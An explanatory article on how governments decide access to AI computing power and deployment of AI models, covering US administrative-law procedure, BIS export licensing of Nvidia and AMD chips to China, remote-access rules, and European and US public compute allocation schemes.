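# How governments decide who may obtain AI computing power and which AI systems may be deployed

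## What is being decided, and the parts of an official decision

Governments control advanced artificial intelligence (AI) largely through decisions about particular applicants, shipments and models. A compute-access decision determines whether someone may buy, rent or use the processing power, or compute, needed to train and run AI systems. A deployment-eligibility decision determines whether an AI system may be released, sold or used, and who may have it.

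A US company that wants to sell chips abroad needs an export licence if the chips are powerful enough to come under export controls. It must apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that issues these licences, and cannot ship the chips until BIS approves. A university group that wants time on a publicly funded supercomputer also needs official approval, in this case because researchers want more hours than the machine has.

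A deployment decision might concern a new model that is good at finding security flaws in software. Officials may want to test it before customers get it. A certifying body may have to check it against a product standard, or a ministry may order the developer to withdraw it a week after launch.

### Licences, filings, designations, orders and allocations

A licence is official permission without which an activity is unlawful. The National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act* defines the term broadly in American law, covering permits, certificates, approvals, registrations and any "other form of permission". The name of the permission therefore matters less than whether the applicant would break the law by going ahead without an answer.

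A filing is a document that a company submits to an authority. If the company may proceed as soon as it has submitted the document, the authority receives information but doesn't make a decision. Acceptance of a filing is in effect a licence when the company must wait for it before proceeding. China requires companies to wait for acceptance before they release some AI services to the public.

A designation is a formal finding that a company or model belongs in a legal category that carries duties or restrictions. A company can be designated without having applied for anything. An order requires one party to do something or to stop doing it. American lawyers also use "order" for the final outcome of almost any individual case, including the grant of a licence. An allocation grants a share of a scarce public resource, such as supercomputer hours. A researcher who does not receive one is still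 free to rent chips commercially.

Disclosure laws are easy to mistake for licensing laws because both require developers to produce documents around the time of release. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is a disclosure law. It requires the developer of a new frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest capability of its time, to publish a transparency report before or when deploying it. Developers with yearly revenues above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments in the report, state the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and publish and follow a safety framework.

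No official has to approve any of this. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* (Public.Law), the Attorney General can sue a large developer afterwards for up to $1 million per violation over missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents or breaches of its own framework. A developer that reports honestly and follows its framework can publish the required documents and release its model on the same day. The governor vetoed a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and a California Legislature analysis called its successor's approach "very light-touch".

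### The parts of a decision

An official decision has the same parts whether it concerns chips or a chatbot: legal power, a trigger, information, a decision-maker, reasons, a hearing, a remedy and review. Most of them appear in the US Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, the general statute on how federal agencies act.

Legal power means a law that allows the authority to take the step in question. Under section 558 of the US Administrative Procedure Act, an agency may impose sanctions and issue orders only within the jurisdiction delegated to it. Without such power, a court can undo even a sensible decision. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) supported requiring approval before release, but concluded that no US agency had the power to restrict the release of frontier models generally. It argued that Congress would have to grant that power in clear terms, because the Supreme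 Court now expects explicit authority for questions of major economic or political significance. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would be technically well suited to the job, but its standards are voluntary and it cannot penalise anyone for ignoring them.

The trigger is whatever brings a case before the authority, such as an application, an accident, or a model that crosses a threshold. A common legal threshold is the number of FLOP used to train a model, which serves as a measure of the model's size. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Ten thousand chips running continuously, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, would need just under four months to reach that number.

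If the rule for when a company must apply is vague, companies have to guess whether it covers them and officials can pick their targets, but a precise rule may measure the wrong thing. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) suggested using a very large amount of compute as a first way to identify the models that matter in *Frontier AI Regulation*, an early proposal for licensing AI models. They warned that better data and new algorithms can also produce leading performance. The US executive order of June 2026 on frontier models instead relies on a classified test of cyber capability, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This test measures the danger more directly, but it is harder for a developer to check in advance whether a model is covered.

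The applicant holds most of the information an authority needs. An authority that cannot demand documents, run tests or inspect premises has to rely on what the applicant tells it. Even with those powers, it needs staff who can understand the information it obtains. Anderljung and colleagues warned that a shortage of expertise can lead to regulatory capture, where the regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Collecting more information also creates a security risk, since a government store of sensitive model details is a target for spies and criminals.

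The person or body making the decision must also be identifiable. When responsibility is unclear, applicants lobby everyone and nobody answers for the result. In formal cases under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), an official who investigates or prosecutes a case may not help decide it. But the U.S. Code exempts initial licence applications from this rule, so it would not stop officials who examined a model from also helping decide whether to license it.

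An applicant refused without reasons cannot tell whether to change the product, find another customer or give up, and a court has little to examine. Under section 555 of the US Administrative Procedure Act, an agency that refuses a written application must promptly notify the applicant. The notice must briefly state the grounds unless the refusal is self-explanatory or confirms an earlier one.

A hearing is a chance to respond to the case, in writing or in person, before the decision becomes final. Without one, factual errors go uncorrected because nobody has asked the party that knows the facts. Section 558 gives the holder of an existing licence written notice and a chance to correct the problem before the agency starts proceedings to suspend or withdraw the licence. The exceptions are wilful misconduct and cases where "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise". An agency that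 believed a model was dangerous would probably invoke the safety exception first.

The remedy is what the decision-maker can do about the problem. An official who can only approve or refuse will block useful products or approve risky ones. Anderljung and colleagues outlined a graded scale of responses. A model with no assessed severe risk would be released without extra restrictions. Where the assessment left real doubt, the developer would limit who received the model's weights (its learned numerical parameters) and monitor the model for perhaps twelve months. A model with some severe risks but also safe uses would need safeguards such as identity checks on customers. A model whose severe risks nobody could confidently reduce would stay unreleased.

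Finally, review lets someone outside the agency correct its decision. In judicial review, a court examines whether the decision was lawful and normally leaves the choice between lawful options to the agency. Under section 706 of title 5 of the U.S. Code, a court must set aside a decision that is arbitrary, breaches a constitutional right, exceeds the agency's statutory power or skips a required procedure. Mark and Scher explain, from Supreme Court precedent, that a decision is arbitrary if, for instance, the agency relies on factors Congress did not intend it to consider or gives an explanation that conflicts with its own evidence. A court can also compel a decision that an agency has unreasonably delayed.

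The weak point of judicial review is timing, because a party must usually wait for final agency action before suing, and a judgment two years later does little for a developer whose model is obsolete by then. Section 705 helps somewhat by allowing a court to postpone a decision's effect where necessary to prevent irreparable injury. If a decision cannot be reviewed at all, the agency faces no legal consequence for ignoring the other requirements.

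### Where the Administrative Procedure Act stops

The US Administrative Procedure Act has separate procedures for rulemaking and adjudication. A rule sets policy for everyone, for instance by listing the chips that need an export licence. Adjudication, which includes licensing, applies the law to one party. For most rules, an agency must publish a proposal, take written comments, explain the final version and usually wait 30 days before the rule takes effect.

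The Act provides a trial-type hearing for individual cases only where another statute calls for a decision on the record after an agency hearing. All other individual cases are handled by informal adjudication, which is by far the most common form of government action. *Administrative Procedure Act*, an overview from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies agency procedure, describes the Act as containing "virtually no procedures" for informal adjudication. Decisions on a new AI licence would fall into this category unless Congress wrote a fuller procedure into the statute that created the licence.

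Military and foreign-affairs functions are exempt from the rulemaking procedure and from the formal hearing. But section 555 still requires brief grounds for a refusal, and section 706 makes no exception for these functions. Courts have read the rulemaking exemption narrowly, and in 1973 ACUS recommended abolishing it. Rules about public property, grants and benefits are also exempt from the rulemaking procedure, and these may well include rules for sharing out public computing time.

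Section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts functions under the 2018 export-control statute, with two exceptions, from nearly all of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the duty to give reasons and the ordinary route to judicial review. An exporter refused a licence for AI chips therefore starts with fewer general protections than an applicant for most other federal permits.

### The argument over permission before release

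In 2023, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, and Jason Matheny, who ran the research organisation RAND, testified to the US Senate in favour of licensing requirements for AI models. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included licences in their framework for an AI law (Salvador, 2024, *Certified Safe*).

Anderljung and colleagues set out the idea in more detail that July. The paper's 24 listed contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all contributors endorsed every claim. A deployment licence would require a developer to show that a frontier model met set safety standards before releasing it widely, much as a drug maker must complete testing before selling a drug. A development licence would apply earlier and could require protection against theft and a risk assessment before a new training run. The paper cites experimental aircraft as a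 precedent because they need a special certificate even for test flights.

The proposal supported licensing only for the highest-risk activities and warned that requiring licenses for the AI systems of 2023 could burden developers more than the danger justified.

The case for prior permission is that some harm cannot be reversed, so a fine afterwards would come too late. Dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly and go unnoticed until after release. Developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in wide use, and copies spread through theft, leaks or open publication. Mark and Scher note that the United States created its Federal Aviation Administration after a mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon in 1956, and that Congress reformed financial regulation after the 2008 crash. They doubt that society would get the same chance to learn after losing control of a system more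 intelligent than people.

The strength of this argument depends on how the model is released. If customers reach it only through the developer's servers, the developer can switch it off, so a power to stop it quickly achieves much of what a licence would, although some harm may happen first. Once the weights are public, nobody can recall them. Theft is even harder to address, because the weights can be stolen before there is any release to license. That was one reason Anderljung and colleagues considered licensing development as well.

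Opponents worry about delay, and writing licence criteria could indeed be slow. According to Mark and Scher, a significant rule goes through up to 90 days of White House review, then 30 to 60 days of public comment (180 for complex rules), then up to 90 more days of review. If both reviews run their full length, the process takes seven months to a year, not counting drafting, so the criteria could be out of date by the time they take effect. Using the military, foreign-affairs and emergency exemptions might shorten this considerably, but the public would lose its chance to comment.

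Licensing can also entrench large companies, because they can spread the cost of tests and lawyers over far more revenue than a newcomer can. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged this and suggested subsidies for smaller developers. They also worried that premature rules would make early guesses hard to revise and slow down safety research.

Another objection is that officials could abuse the power for political ends. An official who can delay a release could do so because of a chatbot's opinions or its owner's quarrel with the government. US courts have long treated unlimited discretion over licences as a route to censorship. According to Mark and Scher, when a licence affects protected speech, courts generally look for clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court and a burden on the government to justify refusal. They think a carefully drafted AI licence would survive a legal challenge,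 because its tests would target conduct such as helping to build a biological weapon, but they admit that the line between conduct and speech is blurry for a system whose output is mostly text. Procedural rules can address this objection better than the others. Published criteria, deadlines and judicial review make a safety power harder to misuse, but they don't improve a regulator's understanding of the technology.

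By mid-2026 American practice had moved only part of the way towards the 2023 proposals. President Trump had rescinded his predecessor's main AI order in January 2025. His order of 2 June 2026 asks developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before wider release. Participation is voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service describes the scheme as stopping short of formal licensing. That same month, the government required Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, even though the United States had no general licence for releasing frontier models.

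## Export licences for AI chips: decisions by a committee of agencies

The United States controls exports of AI chips one application at a time. For example, Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, might apply to sell its H200 chip to an internet company in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) receives the application, but the Departments of State, Defense and Energy may each examine it and object. The agencies can escalate a disagreement through three committees to the President. Courts have almost no role in the process.

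### Whether the chip needs a licence

Nvidia first has to classify the chip. The US control list sorts AI chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by their bit length, which is the number of binary digits used for each number. The H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,832. It performs half as many 16-bit operations a second, which gives the same TPP.

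Since October 2023, a data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more has needed a licence for export to China, and the H200 scores more than three times that. An exporter unsure how its chip is classified can ask BIS, which has 14 days to answer under *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, the part of the export regulations that governs licensing.

A second set of limits determines whether officials review the application under a presumption of denial, meaning the applicant should expect a refusal, or case by case, without that presumption. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule that took effect on 15 January, moved some sales to China and Macau from presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify for case-by-case review, the chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth (the rate at which it exchanges data with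 its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

The H200 falls well within both limits, with a bandwidth of about 4,800. AMD's MI325X is only just within them, with a score of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of about 6,000. BIS named both chips as examples and seems to have set the limits to include them. Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell and Rubin chips stayed outside the new policy, according to The Independent's *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight*.

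To get case-by-case review, Nvidia must certify the chip's speed and also that the exports will not delay any order from a US customer or take up factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. Total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers have received since its launch. If US customers have received a million H200s, at most 500,000 can go to China and Macau.

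Other certifications concern the buyer. Nvidia must confirm that the chips are not for a military user, describe the security of the building that will house them, and list any customers in China or six other countries who will use them remotely. Nvidia can learn most of this only from the Chinese buyer. BIS promises to check "relevant elements" of the certifications routinely, using whatever methods it thinks appropriate.

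An independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must also test a sample from every shipment before it leaves the country. The laboratory may have no financial stake in the sale beyond its fee, and BIS may withdraw its qualification at any time and for any reason. The laboratory can confirm that a chip is as slow as Nvidia described, but it cannot determine who will later use the chip in China.

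### Ninety days on paper

Nvidia files its application through BIS's online system, and the review period starts when BIS registers it. Executive Order 12981, *Administration of Export Controls* (Clinton, 1995), sets out the procedure, and BIS's regulations repeat most of it.

BIS has 9 days for an initial review. It can approve the application, announce that it intends to refuse it, return it, ask for more information or refer it to the other departments. It considers the goods and their use, the reliability of each party and any available intelligence. The Defense Department is particularly interested in items controlled for national security or regional stability, and the limits on AI chips are regional-stability controls.

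Each reviewing department then has 30 days to recommend approval or refusal. A department that recommends refusal must give reasons and cite both the statute and the regulation that support it. Any department that misses the deadline counts as having no objection. If the departments disagree, the application goes to a higher level of review.

| Stage | Who decides, and how | Time allowed | Who can take it further |
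| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First look | BIS | 9 days | BIS refers it to the departments |
| Department review | State, Defense and Energy each make a recommendation | 30 days | Any disagreement goes up |
| Operating Committee | The chair alone, after considering the recommendations | 14 days | Any reviewing department, within 5 days |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Assistant secretaries, by majority vote | 11 days | Any dissenting department, within 5 days |
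| Export Administration Review Board | Cabinet secretaries, by majority vote | 11 days | Any dissenting department, within 5 days |
| President | The President alone | No set limit | Nobody |

The time limits, including the three five-day periods for appeals, add up to 90 days, which is also the overall limit for resolving an application or referring it to the President.

The procedure favours the Commerce Department, whose Secretary appoints the chair of the Operating Committee. The chair can overrule all the other departments. BIS's *Operating Committee (OC)* describes the chair's decision as the first step in resolving a dispute, but it is final if nobody appeals within five days. An appeal to the Advisory Committee needs the signature of a Senate-confirmed official. A further appeal to the Review Board or the President needs a letter from the head of the department, who is unlikely to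 write many about individual shipments.

Commerce chairs the two upper committees but has only one vote on each. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Central Intelligence Agency attend without voting. The 1995 order gave votes to five bodies, but one, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, became part of the State Department in 1999. The remaining four can split evenly, and neither the order nor the regulations provide a way to break a tie.

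Nvidia has a small formal role. It may present information in person at an open session of the Operating Committee, but the regulations mention no such right at the higher levels.

A decision can also take far longer than 90 days, because BIS doesn't count time that the applicant spends answering questions or agreeing to conditions. Nor does it count time for checks on the foreign buyer or talks with another government, provided officials start these promptly. BIS can also return an application without a decision if it has deficiencies that BIS cannot correct, and the 90 days start again when the applicant resubmits it. Clinton's order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so an applicant cannot sue under it when officials miss a deadline.

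### A refusal and the appeal

If BIS decides to refuse a licence, it must notify Nvidia within 5 days. The notice gives the legal basis, names an official the company can talk to, and describes any changes that would make BIS reconsider. It gives the specific reasons for the refusal only as far as national security and foreign policy allow, so an applicant whose customer worries an intelligence agency may learn very little.

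Nvidia then has 20 days to respond. If BIS does not tell Nvidia by the 45th day after the notice that it has changed its decision, the refusal becomes final without another letter, and Nvidia has another 45 days to appeal.

The appeal, under Part 756 of the regulations, goes to the Under Secretary of Commerce for Industry and Security, who runs BIS. The company submits a written argument and may ask for an informal hearing, which the Under Secretary can decline. The Under Secretary must give a written decision with reasons within a "reasonable time", and that decision is final. This procedure can correct a mistake by junior staff, but it is much weaker when the Under Secretary shaped the original decision.

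BIS may revoke any export licence without the notice that most holders of federal licences get. If an applicant obtained a licence with a false statement, the licence counts as void from the day BIS issued it.

### Listing a company

Officials can also act against a buyer without waiting for an application. Exporters need a licence to send specified goods to the foreign companies and other bodies on the Entity List, and BIS usually reviews applications for these licences strictly. The End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the list. Commerce chairs the committee, and its other members are State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury.

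The committee's voting rules make it easier to restrict exports to a company than to permit them. A majority can add a name to the list of restricted companies, but removing or changing an entry takes a unanimous vote, so one department can keep a company on the list against the wishes of all the others. The committee also manages a list of validated end-users, whom exporters may supply with approved goods without individual licences. Adding a name to that list takes a unanimous vote, while a majority can remove one.

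The committee has 30 days to decide on a complete application for validated status, not counting time spent waiting for information. A department that disagrees with the decision can appeal by the same route as for licences, according to the text that CustomsMobile reproduces. A company on the Entity List may ask in writing to be removed, but it cannot appeal to the Under Secretary if the committee refuses.

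The dispute over Megaspeed suggests that these votes matter less when the President's advisers disagree. US officials suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Axios reported, according to Hindustan Times' *Howard Lutnick stalled Trump's Nvidia chip crackdown on China despite repeated orders*, that President Trump approved action against suspected diversion at least three times in 2026. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who runs BIS, reportedly resisted. A Commerce spokesperson denied that the Treasury Secretary had confronted Lutnick over the matter, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

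According to that account, the secretaries of State, Defense and the Treasury all wanted restrictions. Their departments would form a majority on a committee of five. Without the Treasury, State and Defense would have two of four votes, one short of a majority.

### What happened to the H200 applications

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. BIS was already behind on export applications. Reuters had reported in August 2025 that thousands were stalled, and an official called the backlog the longest in more than three decades. Chip applications piled up after the December announcement, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*.

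The government keeps licence applications confidential, so the public would normally know little about what followed. But the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorises these controls, lets a congressional committee publish applications if secrecy would be contrary to the national interest. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, did so on 19 November 2026.

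Nvidia and AMD asked to ship 3.4 million chips to China between December and May. Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026) reports that by 11 May BIS had approved 879,868 of them, or about 26%, across 21 applications. The other 2.5 million were not necessarily denied, since some requests may still have been pending then.

Tencent (150,000 chips), Baidu (43,000) and BYD (4,000) got all the chips they requested. Alibaba got 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 it requested.

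All four companies are on a Pentagon list of alleged Chinese military companies, and they account for 272,000 of the approved chips. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* quotes Chris McGuire, a former US official, who called this "astonishing" and questioned whether Commerce had carried out a serious security review. The dates weaken his criticism somewhat, because only Tencent was on the list throughout. Business Today reports that the Pentagon added the other three in February, withdrew the addition, and formally listed them in June, after the approvals.

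The Pentagon list also uses a different test from the export rules, which require exporters to confirm that the buyer is not a "military end user". The approval of 150,000 chips for Tencent may therefore have been lawful, even though another part of the government had publicly described the company as linked to the Chinese military.

Mast said two other names in Nvidia's applications, Maginfra and New Matrix, were "fake companies" and fronts for smuggling, and New York Times reporters found empty offices at their addresses. This is a more awkward problem for BIS, because checking whether a buyer exists is one of the simpler parts of a review. The released records do not establish how many chips, if any, went to either company.

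Commerce replied that its January rule had added significant security requirements. Nvidia told The Hill that the process took more than half a year and involved strict conditions and limited volumes. That is at least twice the nominal limit, although time that does not count toward the limit may explain the difference.

By May, about ten Chinese companies had US permission to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, but none had received any, partly because the Chinese government had advised them against buying, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. On 14 July, Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far, AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports.

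China then began to issue its own import licences case by case. In August, James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first chips had reached ByteDance and Tencent, and that most of each company's US-licensed allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Nvidia's H200 sales to China were $2.4 billion in the three months to October, about 2.2% of its data-centre revenue. Nvidia has since stopped all H200 shipments to China, including those with US approval.

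### Payments and pressure

Trump's December announcement included a 25% share of the sales for the US government. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD had already agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from chip sales to China as part of a deal to secure export licences.

Such deals raise legal problems because the Export Control Reform Act forbids the government to charge a fee in connection with a licence application, and the US Constitution forbids any tax on exports. For the 25%, the government instead relied on an import tariff under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which lets the President restrict imports on security grounds. The January export rule doesn't mention the 25%, but JD Supra treats the rule and the tariff as a pair. The chips come from factories in Taiwan, so they can incur the tariff if they enter the United States on the way to China.

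An import tariff is a better legal basis than a licence fee, but Engadget reports that the detour it required made the Chinese government worry about hidden vulnerabilities in the chips.

A more serious objection is that a 25% payment to the Treasury does not reduce the risk officials are supposed to weigh, which is that a chip will help a foreign army. The statute also gives no reason to withhold a licence for a safe sale until somebody pays. Supporters can answer that export policy has always served economic aims too, and Clinton's order does tell the Review Board to consider the domestic economy. But the order has the board weigh these interests across departments, and here the President settled the terms before the departments saw an application.

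Kessler also pushed the staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to three people with knowledge of the matter cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*, adds that this sometimes happened over other agencies' objections. That could have been lawful, since the Operating Committee's chair may overrule the other departments and they may choose not to appeal. But an applicant whom BIS refused in those months would have had to appeal to Kessler, who was directing the staff's work.

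Nvidia's influence extended beyond its appearance before the Operating Committee. Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026) relays a Semafor report that Tim Teter, the company's general counsel, spoke on a call in January with more than a dozen officials who were drafting the conditions for H200 sales. Teter told them he had been in a meeting with Trump about the matter and said, "He wants this to go fast."

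The officials wanted sellers to know who a buyer's cloud customers were, and to vet anyone buying more than a few thousand chips. Nvidia called the first condition a deal-killer and asked to raise the threshold in the second to tens of thousands of chips. BIS answered that agencies routinely discuss conditions with companies and that all four departments sign off on the final version. Both points are fair, because a condition that no customer can meet amounts to a refusal. But rival firms and security experts outside government had no comparable chance to argue for stricter terms.

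The bureau may also be too weak to push back. The Straits Times' *Nvidia crisis spurs scrutiny of US agency that oversees chip curbs* describes staff shortages, and people familiar with BIS say its employees had little contact with their counterparts in other agencies. That would make it harder to run a procedure that depends on four departments sharing their doubts.

### A say for Congress

The Export Control Reform Act already requires Commerce to give licence applications and related records to the chair or senior minority member of a relevant congressional committee on request. Congressman Gregory W. Meeks's office announced that he and Senator Elizabeth Warren had made such a request about the plan to approve chip sales to China. Congress usually learns about a sale this way only after the decision, and these powers do not allow it to stop the sale.

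Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act would change that by borrowing from the law on arms sales, under which the President must notify Congress of a large sale and Congress has a fixed period to object. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) reports that the bill would require notice of sales to adversaries if the chip is at least as capable as Nvidia's H20, a weaker model than the H200, and would give Congress 30 days to object. A committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 on 21 January, despite opposition from the White House (Roll Call, 2026).

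A thirty-day notice period would give Congress little time to act, though it would be a long delay for a chip seller. Under the arms-sale law, Congress can block a sale only by passing a joint resolution. The President can veto it, so in practice opponents need two-thirds of both chambers, and they have rarely come close. Notice could still matter because it would give lawmakers the names and quantities before the chips leave. With such notice, the row over the Alibaba and Tencent approvals would probably have happened in the spring instead of November.

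The House Foreign Affairs Committee also advanced the Chip Security Act, which includes a requirement that chipmakers be able to locate their chips after a sale. Nvidia told congressional staff in 2025 that this would need entirely new technology, that smugglers could easily fool it and that it would create security weaknesses. Former staff members told Semafor that they doubted the company's account. If location checks worked, BIS could rely less on buyers' promises when it grants licences.

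### Renting chips instead of buying them

A Chinese company that cannot buy an advanced chip may be able to rent time on one in Malaysia. For years such rentals seemed to need no licence. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its regulations, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. An October 2023 rule restricted exports of advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not expressly mention rentals. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of US AI chips.

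BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule scheduled for publication on 19 November, set out to end this. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that will supply large amounts of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under US arms restrictions. BIS reviews these applications case by case. "Large" means more than 12 million TPP, counting linked data centres together. That is about 758 H200 chips at 15,832 TPP each, close to the rough figure of 750 in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

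The rule covers chips that left the United States long ago. If a data centre in Jakarta starts renting that much power to a Chinese firm, its owner or operator needs a licence from BIS, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get one. Systems that only recommend products or content, such as those used by online shops and social media, are exempt. BIS can also use an "is informed" letter to impose the requirement on a single company.

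A US rule now also requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient belongs to a US-based company and the supplier files reports. The rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that BIS had never enforced.

BIS considers that renting above the threshold now needs a licence, but the legal basis is open to doubt. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over remote access, which Congress hasn't passed. A court might ask why BIS wanted a new power if it already had one. BIS's best answer is that it regulates the use of an exported chip, which is closer to its traditional work than regulating a service. That argument is stronger for a new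 shipment than for a foreign operator whose chips have not moved.

Commentators also disagree about what the rule implies for past rentals. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* says the rule treats the 2023 restriction as having covered rentals all along, which would put years of ordinary business in breach. WilmerHale describes a narrower claim, that the 2023 restriction applied if the Chinese company bought the chips or was the exclusive or main remote user, with more than half of the computing power. BIS has invited companies that broke the 2023 restriction to report themselves.

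The four departments vote on individual licence applications but have no comparable vote on regulations, so this rule did not come out of that procedure. In announcing the rule, BIS (2026) unusually described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes the wording as a sign of disagreement inside the government.

### Outside the ordinary rules of procedure

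The November rule invited comments for 60 days after it took effect, and the January rule did not invite any. Most agencies would struggle to defend this, but the Export Control Reform Act's exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act covers the requirements to consult on new rules and to give reasons, as well as judicial review.

The government justifies the exemption by the need for speed and secrecy. If BIS announced a new restriction three months in advance, foreign buyers could stockpile chips before it took effect. A full statement of reasons could reveal an intelligence source. Judges are also poorly placed to review a prediction about how a foreign army will use a chip.

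These reasons are good ones for a sudden restriction based on secret information, but much weaker for the January rule, which relaxed a restriction. Buyers had no need to stockpile chips before a rule that made them easier to buy, and the President had announced the policy more than five weeks earlier. BIS cited the statutory exemption and gave no separate reason for skipping public comment. A short consultation might have made public the arguments about cloud customers that Nvidia was making in private.

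Critics of the November rule can point to practical problems. WilmerHale found that BIS had not specifically defined how much computing power is "significant" enough to require an existing data centre to seek a licence, or identified exactly which prohibition that licence would lift. Companies usually raise such questions in comments on a draft, but in this case they had to raise them during the 90 days.

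Two court cases show how the exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act affects a company's chances in court. In 2021 the phone maker Xiaomi used the Act to challenge its place on a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies. A federal judge found the evidence thin and suspended the designation, and the Pentagon soon agreed to drop it. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, could not use the Act to challenge its place on the Entity List. It had to argue that Commerce had exceeded its legal powers altogether, a much harder test to meet, and in 2022 a federal appeals court refused to suspend the listing.

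Companies that BIS refuses or restricts can still bring that narrower kind of claim, as well as claims under the Constitution. The narrower claim may work better against the remote-access rule than against most licensing decisions, because the dispute over the rule is about whether Congress gave BIS the power at all. A chip seller with a weak case on that point has little to gain from suing the bureau that will decide its next application.

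## Public computing time: allocation by expert panels

Most university groups could not afford the chips to train a large AI model even if they needed no export licence. Several governments therefore own or subsidise computing power and share it out among researchers and companies. The officials in charge only have to decide who gets computing time, not whether an applicant is dangerous.

Most of these schemes are modelled on research grants. Applicants write a proposal, experts score it (peer review), and a public body makes the award. Queues, lotteries and reserved shares also affect who gets computing time, so the experts' scores are often only part of the decision.

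### The European and American schemes

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) is an EU body that buys supercomputers together with European governments. Its Governing Board consists of the European Commission, 35 participating states and three private members, according to EuroHPC's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025). National centres run the machines, and EuroHPC allocates 35% to 50% of the time on them, according to its *Access to EuroHPC Systems*. Access is free to researchers, companies and public bodies in the EU and associated countries.

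Between December 2021 and October 2025, EuroHPC awarded 145 million node hours to 2,334 projects, as Wood (2025) reports in *The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking*. A node is one of the computers that make up a supercomputer, and EuroHPC's AI nodes have about four graphics processors (GPUs) each. The totals leave out refused applications, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate.

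The largest projects get most of the time. In November 2024, EuroHPC JU presented figures for 289 awards under its larger calls, totalling 90 million node hours. The 75 projects in the largest category received 63 million of those hours, while 25 AI projects shared about one million. EuroHPC has since added several ways to apply for time for AI work. The table is based on *Access to the EuroHPC JU Supercomputers* (2025) by IT4Innovations, the Czech national supercomputing centre.

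| Type of access | Size of award | Who assesses it | Time to a decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Playground (companies new to supercomputers) | 5,000 GPU hours | Technical check only | 2 working days |
| Fast Lane (experienced companies) | 10,000 to 50,000 GPU hours | Technical check only | 4 working days |
| Large Scale (companies) | 50,000 to 2.4 million GPU hours | Industrial innovation group | 2 weeks |
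| AI for Science | 20,000 to 90,000 node hours | AI and technical experts | 1 month |
| Regular | 20,000 to 1.8 million node hours | Scientific and technical experts | 4 months |
| Extreme Scale | 100,000 to 3 million node hours | Scientific and technical experts | 6 months |

In the United States, the pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pools computing time from the National Science Foundation, the Department of Energy and private partners. US researchers, teachers, graduate students, nonprofits and public agencies can apply, and so can small businesses with federal grants, according to Granted AI's *NAIRR Pilot Resource Requests to Advance AI Research*. Applicants must be able to publish their results. The pilot recruits volunteer reviewers and assesses requests monthly. It makes twelve-month awards until the pilot ends or its partners have committed everything they offered.

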